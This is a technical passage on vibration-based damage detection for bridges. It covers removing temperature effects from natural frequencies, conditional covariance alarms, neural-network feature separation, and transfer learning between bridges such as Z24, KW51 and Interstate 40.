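Small angles are likely on bridges. Every frequency falls by the same percentage if warmth softens the whole bridge evenly, and also if deterioration reduces its stiffness evenly, so the angle between the two effects is zero. A traffic jam that spreads mass evenly along a long deck also lowers every frequency by the same percentage. Local damage is easier to separate because it affects some modes more than others. On the Z24, the changes in the three modes tabulated earlier lie 19° from the line of equal percentages after the 95 mm settlement, and 29° from it after the last tendon rupture. These angles are only illustrative, since weather did not change the Z24's frequencies by exactly equal percentages.

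Each additional direction the engineer drops removes more of the damage signal. If damage is equally likely to point in any direction, dropping k of p directions leaves a root-mean-square share of √((p−k)/p) of the signal. With four frequencies, 87% remains after dropping one direction for temperature, and 71% after dropping another for traffic.

Tenelema, Delgadillo and Casas, in *Bridge damage detection and quantification under environmental effects by Principal Component Analysis*, show the loss in a simulation. They calculated six frequencies from a computer model of a 20-metre steel bridge whose stiffness falls evenly as the temperature rises. For undamaged cases, they could estimate the temperature from the position along the first component, getting −10.3 °C when the simulated temperature was −10 °C. They then held the temperature at 20 °C and removed 50%, 70% and 90% of the stiffness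 in one region. With each step, the position along the first component moved further towards the hot end, as if the bridge had warmed. The second component still revealed the damage in all three cases, but because the frequencies were simulated, there was little to obscure small movements across the temperature direction.

### What helps when the angle is small

One remedy is to measure the temperature. In the 10° example, regression reduces the scatter along the temperature direction without deleting that direction. If the scatter is 0.3% after subtracting the prediction, the crack's movement of 1.20% along the direction is four standard deviations. Without the thermometer, seasonal scatter along the same direction might be 2%, which would hide the crack's movement. Using the Mahalanobis distance with every component kept does not avoid this problem, because it divides the movement along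 each axis by the scatter along that axis.

Another approach is to add a feature that changes with damage but not with temperature. Uniform softening leaves the shape of each mode unchanged, while a crack changes the shape nearby. If a mode-shape measurement moves by 0.5% with the crack and not at all with temperature, the remaining signal in the example rises from 0.21% to 0.54%. However, mode shapes are harder to measure precisely than frequencies, and sun on one side of a deck can change them too.

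The engineer can also average readings. The mean of 25 has a fifth of the error of one, so a remainder of two standard deviations becomes about ten. This works only if the errors are independent, and readings from the same afternoon share much of their error. If the angle is zero and nobody has measured the temperature, no processing of the frequencies will help, and the engineer needs a different sensor or an inspection.

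### Combinations that stay stable over time

Cointegration comes from econometrics, where it describes quantities that drift individually but keep a stable relation to each other. Cross, Worden and colleagues, in *Cointegration and SHM of Bridges*, propose it as a way to purge trends that several monitored variables share. The aim is to find weights β for which the combination

εₜ = β₁y₁ₜ + β₂y₂ₜ + … + βₚyₚₜ

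is stationary, meaning that its average and spread do not drift over time. Here y₁ₜ to yₚₜ are the frequencies at time t. If temperature always lowers two frequencies by equal percentages, the difference between their percentage changes is such a combination.

Gowdridge, Cross and colleagues (2022), in *A topological analysis of cointegrated data*, set out the steps. The engineer first checks that all the frequencies drift in a similar way. The usual check, the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, fits

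Δyₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + Σ bⱼΔyₜ₋ⱼ + error

where Δ is the change from one reading to the next. If ρ is clearly negative, the series tends to return to its average. If ρ is close to zero, the series wanders. The engineer takes differences between successive readings until the series stops wandering, and all the frequencies should need the same number of rounds. The Johansen procedure, an eigenvalue calculation, then gives the weights, starting with those for the most stationary combination. After that, the engineer monitors the combination and treats a lasting change in it as possible damage.

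The sin θ limit applies here too. Weights that cancel temperature are perpendicular to the temperature direction, so the combination can show at most a fraction sin θ of the damage. With more than two frequencies it may show less, because a single combination covers only one of the remaining perpendicular directions. The test is also a slightly awkward fit for bridges, because it was designed for series that wander indefinitely, while a bridge's frequencies follow a yearly cycle that cannot be seen in a few months of data.

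Frost causes a more practical problem, because one fixed set of weights assumes that the frequencies keep the same ratios at all temperatures. Worden and Cross, in *On Engle-Granger Cointegration Using Treed Gaussian Processes*, point out that the Johansen procedure is optimal when the shared trends are linear and fails otherwise. In one simulated system in *Dynamics of Civil Structures, Volume 2*, the combination stayed stable in mild weather but varied widely in the cold, and it did not reveal the simulated damage. Shi, Worden and Cross (2018), in *A regime-switching cointegration approach for removing environmental and operational variations*, therefore let the weights differ between regimes.

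Gowdridge and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a flexible method of fitting curves, to predict the Z24's second frequency from the other three. They chose the second because its relationship with temperature bends most clearly at freezing point. They trained one version on the first 1,000 readings, which contained no large change in temperature, and another on 1,000 readings that included a severe cold spell. The effect of temperature remained visible in the first version's residual but not in the second's. This comparison tests how well the method removes the effect of temperature, not how well it finds damage. Predicting one frequency from the others could also hide damage, since damage that lowers all four in their usual proportions lowers the prediction along with the measurement.

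### Separate models for cold and warm weather

If the relation between temperature and frequency has a kink at 0 °C, an engineer can fit one model on each side of it. Soo Lon Wah and colleagues did this for the Z24 bridge. They plotted the first principal component of the four frequencies against temperature, using the first 2,000 readings from the healthy bridge, some of them taken during frost. They then split the readings into a cold group and a warm group with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats data as a mix of several bell-shaped distributions.

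They fitted a straight line to each group and extended it to extreme temperatures, −40 to 6 °C for the cold line and −20 to 80 °C for the warm one. The ends of each line served as reference points. To check a new reading, they added it to each set of reference points and recalculated the first two principal components, P₁ and P₂. They then measured its distance from the line aP₁ + bP₂ + c = 0 through the reference points:

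d = |aP₁ + bP₂ + c| / √(a² + b²)

The alarm limit was the average distance in the baseline plus three standard deviations. The method needs temperature data only to build the two models. Afterwards, the position of a reading along each line shows which model applies, and readings near 0 °C can belong to both.

The method correctly classified 99% of the healthy readings and 97.2% of the damaged ones, a strong result for a bridge with such a sharp kink. The test shows that the cold model prevents most false alarms in winter. But every damaged reading fell in the warm group, so whether the method can find damage in frost remains untested. That would be harder, because a damaged bridge in severe frost can have some of the same frequencies as a healthy bridge in mild frost.

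*Mitigating Environmental and Operational Variability in Bridge SHM* (Kashfi, 2025), a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, extends this idea. It groups the baseline into regimes, then calculates a Mahalanobis distance from only the baseline readings most similar to the new reading. The table gives the results for the Z24. All three methods had a false-alarm rate of 0.49%.

| Method | Damaged readings missed |
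|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from the whole baseline | 98.69% |
| Distance from similar readings | 1.31% |
| Distance from similar readings, after grouping into regimes | 0.88% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from comparing each reading with similar ones. Grouping the readings first adds less than half a percentage point. The ordinary distance probably performs badly because a few frost readings stretch the covariance matrix, and the limit has to be high enough to avoid flagging them. Kashfi warns that a short baseline may not contain all the regimes a bridge will experience, in which case a new reading has no suitable neighbours.

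### Temperature changes the scatter too

On real bridges, the scatter that remains after removing the average effect of the weather varies with the weather, but all the methods so far assume it is the same in all weather, at least within a regime. Shi, Worden and Cross (2019), in *A cointegration approach for heteroscedastic data based on a time series decomposition*, noted that the variance of monitoring data often changes with the seasons. Statisticians at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg have since shown that the correlations between features change too.

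In *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring*, Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss (2026) estimated the correlations between pairs of KW51's frequencies at different temperatures and humidities. The correlations were highest in cold, humid weather and fell as it became warmer and drier. The data contain few readings below freezing, so the values there are uncertain, but two quite different estimation methods gave the same pattern. A likely reason is that frost in the ballast under the tracks stiffens the whole bridge by varying amounts, which changes many of its frequencies at once.

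An example with one frequency shows why this matters. Suppose an engineer has subtracted the predicted average perfectly, and the remaining scatter has a standard deviation of 0.01 Hz in mild weather and 0.05 Hz in frost. If a fifth of the readings come from frost, the standard deviation of all of them together is

√(0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.05²) = 0.024 Hz

A limit of three standard deviations is then 0.072 Hz all year round. It flags about 15% of healthy readings in frost. In mild weather, it usually misses damage that lowers the frequency by 0.04 Hz, although that is four times the normal scatter in those conditions. Separate limits of 0.03 Hz in mild weather and 0.15 Hz in frost give a false-alarm rate of 0.3% in both, and the monitor then finds most of the damage in mild weather. It still misses the damage in frost, because a shift of 0.04 Hz is smaller than the normal scatter.

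With several features, the engineer needs a covariance matrix that depends on the conditions. One estimate is a weighted average over the baseline readings:

Σ(z) = Σᵢ K(zᵢ − z) rᵢrᵢᵀ / Σᵢ K(zᵢ − z)

Here rᵢ is the residual of reading i after subtracting the predicted average, and the weight K is large for readings taken in conditions close to z and small for others. The matrix then goes into a conditional Mahalanobis distance:

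d² = (x − m(z))ᵀ Σ(z)⁻¹ (x − m(z))

The method's inputs are the features and a measurement of every condition in z, both during the baseline and afterwards. Its weakness is the amount of data it needs. Eight frequencies have 36 variances and covariances, and the engineer has to estimate each one as a function of the weather, including rare weather. If the entries are estimated separately, they may also contradict each other, for example by implying a correlation above one. The remedy is to blend the covariance matrix with a simpler one that ignores correlations.

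### Sandbags on the Vahrendorfer Stadtweg

Neumann, Mendler and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions*, tested the idea on the Hamburg bridge with the sandbags. The bridge is 50 metres long, and the load at its middle rose from 680 to 1,420 and then 2,160 kg, staying at each weight for ten days. The training data were hourly averages from six strain gauges, recorded from July 2023 to 17 February 2024, before the first sandbag went on the deck on 22 February.

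They compared three corrections. One dropped the first principal component, another subtracted the average strain predicted from temperature, and the last also adjusted the covariance for temperature. All three used the same kind of alarm, based on a running average of the corrected readings

ωₜ = (1 − κ)ωₜ₋₁ + κxₜ

in which a small κ gives the alarm a long memory and κ = 1 gives it none. Each cell shows the number of false alarms, then the detection rate for the sandbags.

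| κ | First component dropped | Predicted average subtracted | Covariance adjusted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7, 0% | 9, 0% | 12, 100% |
| 0.2 | 9, 0% | 11, 0% | 6, 87% |
| 0.3 | 12, 0% | 15, 0% | 6, 76% |
| 1.0 | 85, 0% | 92, 0% | 21, 64% |

The two simpler corrections never detected the sandbags, even at the heaviest load. Adjusting the covariance made the sandbags detectable and, in most settings, also produced fewer false alarms.

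The gap between 0% and 64% or more is large, but the false alarms were counted mostly on data that the models had already fitted. The reported counts and percentages imply about 5,400 hourly readings, roughly the length of the training period. Only four healthy days separate the training data from the first sandbag, and the analysis includes no healthy period afterwards, so some of the alarms in late February and March could reflect unfamiliar weather. In the related analysis by Neumann and colleagues, which also adjusted the covariance, the simpler model flagged under 1% of readings in the three weeks before the sandbags, so weather alone would probably not produce a detection rate of 64%. The alarm score was also higher for the heaviest load than for the two lighter ones, as expected if it responded to weight.

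The researchers also had to manually widen the temperature bands they averaged over, because their automatic procedure selected very narrow ones that gave unstable results between 10 and 15 °C, where they had few readings. Even with wider bands, the method still raised false alarms in mid-October at around 10 °C.

### Fewer winter alarms on KW51

The change to detect on KW51 was the 2019 repair. Neumann and colleagues compared five ways of estimating the covariance conditional on steel temperature and humidity, training on four months of readings from before the repair. The clusters of winter false alarms that earlier methods had produced largely disappeared, and the alarms after the start of the repair remained. A random forest raised its first alarm one to three days before the other methods but gave more false alarms when the alarm limit was low. The weighted average flagged the fewest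 readings after the repair. It performs worst with several weather variables, because even the most similar baseline day may then be quite different from the current one.

*Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* attempted a harder task on the same bridge, looking for the replacement of some rails in May 2021. It tracked one frequency through each day after the repair, up to September 2022. An alarm that corrected only the average went off 17 times in the reference period, 14 of them on days at or below 2 °C. When the covariance could also vary with the day's lowest temperature, the alarm went off once.

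That improvement applies to the data used to fit the model. In the following 18 months, the simpler alarm went off five times and missed the rail works. The adjusted alarm went off eight times, including on the last day of the works and the two days after it. The other five were probably false, so the two methods had about the same number of false alarms on new data. The adjusted alarm detected the works only after the rails had changed. For the previous nine days, new rails had lain on the sleepers beside the old ones, adding almost 14 tonnes (120 kg per metre over 115 metres) without setting off the alarm. Nearly a third of the frequency readings were missing, which made the task harder.

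### A network that splits damage from everything else

A neural network can in principle learn to separate damage from other effects using raw vibration, without a thermometer or hand-picked frequencies. Jian and colleagues built one that converts each ten-second window x into two lists of 128 numbers. One list, z_dmg, is meant to hold what relates to damage, and the other, z_ndmg, everything else. Training tries to reduce three errors, called losses, to push information into the right list.

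The first loss makes the two lists together describe the signal. One part of the network rebuilds the window from both lists, and the loss is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version:

L₁ = mean (x − x̂)²

The second loss uses only z_dmg. Another part of the network has to produce the window's spectrum s from that list alone, which pushes it to hold the positions of the natural frequencies:

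L₂ = mean (s − ŝ)²

The third loss applies only to windows from a baseline in which the structure's condition did not change. It pairs these windows up and penalises differences between the z_dmg lists in each pair, since the pair shares a condition and differs only in excitation, weather and noise. It has three terms:

L₃ = 25 L_inv + 25 L_var + L_cov

L_inv is the average squared difference within pairs. If training used only this term, the network could reduce it to zero by giving every window the same list. L_var prevents this by adding a penalty of 1 − σ whenever a number's standard deviation σ across the baseline is below 1. L_cov penalises correlations between the 128 numbers, so that they do not all carry the same information. Training minimises 100 L₁ + 100 L₂ + L₃. The alarm then uses the Mahalanobis distance of z_dmg from the baseline.

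L_inv and L_var partly conflict here. In the image recognition work this loss comes from, each pair is two altered copies of one picture, so a network can give the copies similar outputs while different pictures still vary. In a bridge baseline, the pairs are different windows of a structure in a single condition. If the pairing is effectively random, L_inv equals 2σ² for each number and L_var equals 2(1 − σ), so their sum is smallest at σ = 0.5. The damage list therefore has to keep some of the baseline's variation, which can only come from things other than damage.

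### Results on the openLAB bridge and a gearbox

Jian and colleagues recorded the openLAB bridge with six accelerometers over three days, switching its two shakers on and off in different combinations. On the second day, engineers loaded one girder until it cracked. The cracks grew from 0.1 to 0.5 mm wide, and the loading left a permanent sag of 5.7 mm. On the third day, they drilled into the concrete and cut steel strands. The baseline came only from the first afternoon, so data from the undamaged bridge the next morning could be used to test whether the network had learned to ignore a change in conditions.

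| Shakers running | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 7.7% |
| On the undamaged span | 25.8% | 43.0% |
| On the damaged span | 15.5% | 43.9% |
| Both | 35.8% | 72.4% |
| All windows together | 19.8% | 32.4% |

The network detected more damage when the shaking was stronger, but it also flagged so many more healthy windows that the list clearly still contains information about the shaking. Without shakers, the condition closest to ordinary monitoring, it flagged 42 of 546 damaged windows. It would have flagged about 18 if it flagged damaged windows only as often as healthy ones, so it did detect the damage, but weakly. Jian and colleagues attribute the modest results partly to the damage being limited to a single girder. The spectra may also be too coarse, since their steps of 0.195 Hz are about as large as the largest shift that the KW51 repair caused. The study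 gives one false-alarm rate for the afternoon and the morning together, so it is hard to judge how much worse the network did on the new morning.

They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, training each version three times. Versions that lacked L₂, L₃ or both flagged 1% to 6% of damaged windows, a smaller share than the 3% to 9% of healthy windows they flagged. Simple hand-picked features, such as the standard deviation and the position of the highest peak, did slightly better, flagging 11% of damaged windows and 8% of healthy ones. The full network flagged 32% and 20%, respectively. Because it raises more alarms of both kinds, comparing every version at the same false-alarm rate would be fairer.

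The gearbox results look much better. A laboratory rig ran a healthy gearbox and seven with faults such as a cracked or missing tooth, each at three top speeds. The network flagged 75.2% of faulty windows and 10.5% of healthy ones, while versions of the network with parts removed did no better than guessing. However, the score did not follow the severity of the fault. Small pits in a gear scored higher than a missing tooth, probably because the pits cause repeated sharp impacts.

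Both tests have the leakage problem described for bearings. The windows overlap by half, and in the gearbox test Jian and colleagues assigned them to training and test sets at random. Each combination of fault and speed came from a single 60-second recording, so the network may have relied on features of the recording, or of how the rig was reassembled, as well as on the fault. On the bridge, 1,429 of the 2,040 training windows came from after the loading began. The network trained on their signals and spectra, without labels, before the test. The owner of an undamaged bridge would have no such windows to train on.

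### What one afternoon can teach about a year

The third loss treats any variation during the baseline as harmless, much as principal component analysis does. A network trained on one afternoon of data, with shakers switching on and off, can learn the effects of shaking, sensor noise and perhaps a few degrees of warming. Over the whole three-day openLAB experiment, temperatures ranged only from 1 to 14 °C, according to weather records, and the bridge carries no regular traffic. The network therefore could not learn how the bridge behaves in hard frost, in a hot summer or under regular traffic.

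Measuring the temperature does not make up for so little variety. Take the invented bridge from the previous section, whose frequency falls by 0.01 Hz per degree in mild weather, with scatter of 0.03 Hz. Suppose an engineer takes 100 independent readings in one afternoon while the temperature changes by 3 °C. The standard error of the slope is the scatter divided by √100 times the standard deviation of the temperatures:

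0.03 / (10 × 0.87) = 0.0035 Hz per degree

That is a third of the slope. On a day 20 °C colder, the prediction could easily be off by 0.07 Hz, about half the 0.15 Hz change that damage causes on this bridge. If the same 100 readings covered a range of 30 °C, the error would be a tenth as large. Neither figure includes the effect of the kink at 0 °C, which the engineer can estimate only with readings from both sides of it.

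A baseline of a few hours makes sense when the comparison covers an equally short period, such as a load test or drilling next to a girder. The engineer can then check whether the bridge changed between two and four o'clock in similar weather. For year-round monitoring, the same few hours of recording would be far more useful if spread over a year, for example as half an hour on a cold night, a hot afternoon and a busy morning in each season.

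## Does a model trained on one bridge work on another?

A model trained only on recordings of a healthy bridge, even a full year of them, cannot tell a cracked girder from a settled pier. It also needs labelled examples of damage, which exist for only a few structures, such as the Z24 and Interstate 40 bridges. Far more bridges need monitoring. National Highways, the main highways agency in the UK, managed 9,392 bridges in 2020. In Italy, a programme that began in 2022 aims to fit 1,000 bridges with vibration sensors by 2026 for €275 million, according to *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks*.

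Population-based monitoring pools data from many structures so that damage seen on one can help diagnose the others. It is easiest for near-identical structures, such as wind turbines of the same model, and harder for bridges because few share a design.

### Healthy bridges differ more than damage changes them

The Z24's first natural frequency was 3.88 Hz at the start of the tests and 3.69 Hz after the worst pier settlement. A classifier trained on these two states would put its threshold halfway between them, at about 3.79 Hz. On the Interstate 40 bridge, the first natural frequency was 2.48 Hz before the cuts and 2.30 Hz after the last one, so the threshold would be 2.39 Hz. The Z24 classifier would label the Interstate 40 bridge damaged in every state, including the undamaged one, and the Interstate 40 classifier would label the Z24 undamaged in every state.

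The two undamaged bridges differ in frequency by 36%, while the damage changed these frequencies by 4.9% and 7.3%. Training on both bridges together may not help. If most of the damaged records come from one bridge and most of the healthy ones from the other, a model can score well by recognising the bridge rather than the damage, as the bearing models did with individual bearings.

### Matching the healthy data

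Domain adaptation means adjusting data or a model from one setting so that it works in another with few or no labels. The setting with labels is the source, and the one without is the target. The simplest version, normal condition alignment, uses only data from periods when both structures were healthy. It rescales each target feature x so that its healthy average and spread match those of the source:

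z = σ_S (x − μ_T)/σ_T + μ_S

Here μ_T and σ_T are the average and standard deviation of the target's healthy readings, and μ_S and σ_S are those of the source.

Suppose the source bridge has a healthy frequency of 4.00 Hz with a standard deviation of 0.04 Hz. A crack lowers the frequency to 3.80 Hz, so the classifier's threshold is set halfway between, at 3.90 Hz. The target bridge has a healthy frequency of 2.50 Hz with a standard deviation of 0.02 Hz. A target reading of 2.40 Hz is five standard deviations low. Rescaled to the source's mean and standard deviation, it becomes 4.00 − 5 × 0.04 = 3.80 Hz, and the source classifier correctly flags it.

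Suppose the target stands in a harsher climate and its healthy readings have a standard deviation of 0.05 Hz. The same 2.40 Hz is then only two standard deviations low and becomes 3.92 Hz, which passes. The crack lowers the frequency by the same amount as before, but the weather has changed the scaling. Removing the effect of temperature from both bridges' readings before scaling would reduce this problem.

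The features also have to describe the same thing. The second mode of one bridge may bend the deck while the second mode of another twists it. Engineers check this with the modal assurance criterion, which compares two mode shapes φ_a and φ_b:

MAC = (φ_aᵀφ_b)² / ((φ_aᵀφ_a)(φ_bᵀφ_b))

It is 1 when the shapes are the same and 0 when they have nothing in common.

### The assumption about damage

Alignment works only if a given aligned reading means the same thing on both structures. In symbols, with y for the condition of the structure and φ now for the adjustment applied to the readings,

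p_S(y | φ(x)) = p_T(y | φ(x))

In practice, a model trained on one bridge will work on another only if damage moves the features in a similar direction and by a similar amount on both. Engineers cannot test this with data from undamaged bridges, no matter how much they have.

The two demolition bridges show how a model trained on one bridge can fail on another. At the end of the Z24 tests, mode 1 was 1.3% below its starting frequency and mode 2 was 6.0% below. The last cut on the Interstate 40 bridge lowered mode 1 by 7.3% and mode 2 by 4.1%. A classifier trained on the Z24, where mode 2 fell more than mode 1, would have learned the wrong pattern for the Interstate 40 bridge. The two bridges were damaged in different ways, but an owner does not know in advance what kind of damage the next bridge will suffer.

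### Learning shared features

Matching averages and spreads treats each feature separately, so an engineer can also match how the features vary together. If that isn't enough, an algorithm can search for new features in which the two bridges look alike.

One common family of methods minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the averages of the transformed data:

MMD = ‖ (1/n_S) Σ φ(x_i) − (1/n_T) Σ φ(x_j) ‖

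The first sum runs over the source readings and the second over the target readings. If φ leaves the readings unchanged, the distance is the difference between their means. If φ also includes their squares, the distance depends on their spreads too. Transfer component analysis looks for a combination of features that makes this distance small while keeping most of the variation in the data.

Joint distribution adaptation also tries to match healthy data from the source bridge with healthy data from the target bridge, and damaged with damaged. Because the target data has no labels, the method predicts them with the source classifier, aligns each class, retrains the classifier and repeats. As Zhang and Liang point out, early wrong predictions can carry through the later rounds.

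Adversarial methods use a neural network with three parts. The first turns a recording into features, the second predicts damage from them using the source labels, and the third predicts which bridge the recording came from. Training adjusts the first part to minimise

L = L_damage − λ L_bridge

where the two terms are the errors of the damage and bridge predictions, and λ sets their relative weight. The minus sign rewards features that make the bridge hard to identify. Zhang and Liang warn that pushing this too far can mask subtle damage.

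A theoretical result explains the limits of all these adaptation methods. The error on the target structure depends on the error on the source structure, the distance between their data, and how much the readings that indicate damage differ between the two structures. Adaptation can reduce the first two. Measuring the third requires labels from the target structure, and adaptation may increase it.

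### When adaptation makes results worse

Negative transfer means that using the source data gives a worse model than using the target data alone. Poole, Dervilis and colleagues (2025), in *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring*, write this as

R(A(D_S, D_T)) > R(A(∅, D_T))

where A is the training method, D_S and D_T are the source and target data, ∅ means no source data, and R is the expected loss on the target.

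Adapting a model to another bridge can fail even when neither bridge behaves unusually. In the example, half of the source bridge's readings are healthy at 4.00 Hz and half are damaged at 3.80 Hz, so their overall average is 3.90 Hz. The target bridge has only healthy readings, which average 2.50 Hz. If an engineer matches the overall averages instead of the healthy ones, the target's readings shift to an average of 3.90 Hz, exactly on the threshold, and about half of them raise an alarm. A plain novelty detector trained on the target would do far better.

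Adaptation can also remove the change that a monitor is supposed to find. Zhang and Liang describe a study that aligned data from before and after strengthening work on KW51 and a French railway bridge, so that an existing detector could keep working without new labels. This is useful when the owner knows about the work, but the KW51 repair is the same change that Yan and others tried to detect. Automatic alignment, like a scheduled baseline update, could cause a monitor to treat damage as normal.

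### Three laboratory bridges in a climate chamber

Poole and colleagues tested transfer on three small bridges built from one kit. Each had a three-metre deck on two I-beams with four supports, placed to give a central span of 1.56, 1.37 or 1.29 m. The natural frequency of a simple beam varies with the inverse square of its span, so shortening the span from 1.56 to 1.29 m would raise the frequency by about 45%. The increase is probably somewhat smaller for a deck that continues over its supports.

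The team shook the bridges inside an environmental chamber, cooling the first to −15 °C and the second to −5 °C. A wet fabric sheet on the deck froze and stiffened the structure, much as asphalt does on a real bridge. The team tested the third bridge only at room temperature. To imitate damage, they attached masses of 21.6 or 64.4 g to the central span of a 30 kg deck. Even the larger mass is 0.2% of the deck's, so it should lower a natural frequency by a few tenths of a per cent.

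The classifier used the first two natural frequencies, whose mode shapes matched well across all three bridges. The healthy ranges of these frequencies did not overlap between bridges. As expected, a classifier trained on one bridge did poorly on another without adjustment. Normal condition alignment improved its performance, but it still did much worse than a classifier trained on fully labeled data from the target bridge.

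The team then combined transfer with active learning, in which the model selects readings for an engineer to check. The alignment served as a starting estimate that each new label could correct. For every reading, the model calculated a probability p_c for each condition c, and from these its uncertainty:

η = −Σ p_c log p_c / log C

C is the number of conditions. The team treated η as the probability of an inspection. If the conditions are equally likely, η is 1 and an inspection always follows. If one condition has a probability of 99%, η is roughly 0.05.

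| Source → target | Readings inspected with transfer | Readings inspected without transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1 → bridge 2 | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| Bridge 2 → bridge 1 | 12.0% | 31.5% |

After all the readings, the model with transfer classified the conditions at least as well as the model without it. A few labels from the first damage state also improved its recognition of damage that the target bridge had not yet suffered. This is the stronger argument for transfer, because a model trained only on the target bridge cannot do that.

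On a road bridge that produces six records a day, inspecting 10% of them would mean about four inspections a week. Poole and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not keep to a fixed inspection budget. They represented damage with the same few masses in the same places on bridges built from one kit, which nearly guaranteed that damage would act similarly across the bridges, as the method assumes. They also split the readings at random, so training and test readings came from the same series of tests.

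Negative transfer occurred on the third bridge, where the alignment used only 14 healthy readings. If readings are independent and normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from 14 of them is uncertain by about 20%, and the formula multiplies every later reading by that error. When the first bridge was the source, the worst tenth of the hundred repeats performed worse than the model without transfer at some stages. Labels corrected many poor starting alignments, but only if the method allowed large corrections. With a tighter limit, labels hardly changed the worst alignments.

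Zhang and Liang summarise another laboratory study, of multi-span girder bridges, in which training on several configurations gave more robust results than training on any single one. Training on more bearings had likewise helped in the bearing experiments.

### Transfers to and from the Z24

Many field studies use the Z24 bridge because its data are labeled. Zhang and Liang describe transfers between it and three other bridges (S101, KW51 and a French railway bridge), mostly using natural frequencies. They report that alignment let a classifier trained on one bridge work on the other, but they seldom give an accuracy.

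In a study of several prestressed concrete bridges at temperatures from 10 to 36 °C, accuracy in telling healthy from damaged rose from below 30% to above 90% after joint distribution adaptation. Random guessing between two classes would average 50%. A classifier could easily score below 30% if nearly all the readings from the new bridge fell on one side of its threshold and were therefore put in the same class.

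A harder test allows only healthy data from the target structure. In *Zero-Shot Transfer Learning for Structural Health Monitoring using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Soleimani-Babakamali and colleagues (2022) transferred a damage detector between three structures: the Z24 bridge, a one-third-scale three-storey steel frame and a laboratory model of a stadium grandstand. They trained a network on the source to tell healthy spectra from artificial ones generated by a second network, and used the source's damaged data to choose the best version. They then reordered and rescaled the target's spectra to resemble the source's. The highest AUC was 0.95.

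It is surprising that training a model on a steel frame could help it detect damage in a concrete bridge. The method may need only the weak assumption that damage makes a spectrum look unlike the healthy one. In that case, it is closer to novelty detection than to transferring knowledge about cracks. Some of the damage was also easy to detect, since removing braces lowered the frame's first frequency from 7.62 Hz to as little as 4.76 Hz, a drop of up to 38%.

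The Z24 data included seven damage states but only one healthy measurement, so the test also cannot show whether the detector would flag an undamaged bridge on another day.

Some transfer between bridges requires no damage labels. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks* starts with a finite element model of the Volumni Bridge in Italy and trains a neural network to reproduce the model's frequencies and mode shapes much faster. Engineers then keep part of the network and retrain the rest for the Méndez-Núñez Bridge in Spain, using fewer simulations than a new network would need. The network can estimate where stiffness has fallen and by how much. The transfer mostly saves computation, since the second bridge still needs its own calibrated finite element model. The monitoring data came from both real bridges, but the damage was simulated.

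### How researchers test transfer

Zhang and Liang reviewed 68 studies published up to October 2025. They found that differences in data sets, measures of success and test procedures make the results hard to reproduce or compare. Most studies used one source and one task, and many did not report how uncertain their predictions were. The field also has no agreed way to measure whether two structures are similar enough to transfer a model between them, so an engineer cannot easily tell beforehand whether transfer will help.

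About two fifths of the studies in the review's tables concern transfer from simulations to real measurements. One of these studies transferred a detector from a 32 m span to a 24 m span, but both spans were simulated.

Poole and colleagues also point out that most earlier studies assumed the target data already contained unlabelled readings from every damage state of interest. Joint distribution adaptation needs something like this because it matches the damaged readings of the two bridges, but a bridge in service normally has no such readings. If a study does not state what the target data contained during adaptation, its accuracy may have been measured under conditions that no bridge owner will face.

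### Models pre-trained on several bridges

Another approach is to train one large network on unlabelled vibration data from many structures (pre-training), then adjust it for each task with less data (fine-tuning). Language and image models are trained this way, but on far more data. *Towards a Universal Vibration Analysis Dataset* (2025) notes that vibration analysis has no comparable large, labelled collection. The paper proposes one, starting with public recordings of rolling bearings. Pre-training on these recordings improved a network's results on a smaller data set.

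Benfenati, Bedoya Velez and colleagues pre-trained a network on data from three Italian viaducts (*Foundation Models for Structural Health Monitoring*, 2024). They hid 80% of each spectrogram, a picture of how a signal's spectrum changes over time, and trained the network to fill in the hidden part. They then fine-tuned it to detect damage on one viaduct and estimate traffic on the other two.

On the first viaduct, the network trained on seven days of data from after a strengthening job in 2019. The test used four other days from after the job as "normal" and four days from before it as "anomalous". Using the median of 60 consecutive results, the network was correct 99.92% of the time and principal component analysis 75.76%. Principal component analysis needed 240 results, about 20 minutes of data, to match the network. On the longer of the two traffic data sets, the network explained 54%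 of the variation in the number of vehicles, compared with 10% for the best earlier method.

The network was tested on new recordings from the same three viaducts that supplied its pre-training data. The study therefore shows that one network can serve several bridges it was trained on, and Benfenati and colleagues report that pre-training on all three worked better than training a separate network for each. The study does not show how the network would perform on a fourth bridge. Like the KW51 comparison, the damage test cannot separate the effect of the strengthening from other differences between the two periods.

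Yan trained a network of the same family on data from the KW51 bridge alone, and it did no better than principal component analysis. The contrast with the Italian viaduct study might mean that pre-training makes the larger network worthwhile. It might equally mean that the viaduct data were easier, since the two studies differ in almost everything else.

To test whether a model works on a new bridge, researchers would have to leave whole bridges out of pre-training and compare the pre-trained model with a detector trained only on each left-out bridge. Zhang and Liang describe a study close to this test, in which a network trained on several bridges reached high accuracy on one absent from its training data. If that result holds for real damage on bridges of different designs, it would be the best evidence yet for population-based monitoring. The new bridge's owner would still need recordings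 made while it was undamaged to set the alarm threshold.

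## How well do detectors find known damage on benchmark bridges?

Before an owner relies on a detector, engineers should test it on a bridge where they know what changed and when. Only a few bridges have public data for such a known-damage test, and studies split the recordings and set the alarm differently, so their results are hard to compare. Yan avoided this problem by running the same procedure on three bridges.

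### One procedure on three bridges

KW51 is a railway bridge in Leuven that workers repaired in 2019. The Vänersborg bridge in Sweden is a steel drawbridge from 1914–1916 that carries a railway over a canal, and one of its truss members cracked in March 2023. The Chillon viaduct in Switzerland is a concrete road bridge that stayed undamaged throughout. For each bridge, Yan randomly assigned whole recordings of the reference condition, 60% to training, 20% to setting the alarm limit and 20% to testing. Yan used recordings of the changed condition only for testing.

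The detector turns each one-minute window into an image of 100 time steps by 200 frequencies. Principal component analysis keeps enough directions to explain 95% of the variance in the training images, and the score is the mean squared error in reconstructing a new image from those directions. KW51 needed 810 directions, half as many as its 1,620 training images, so much of the variation is probably random noise in short recordings.

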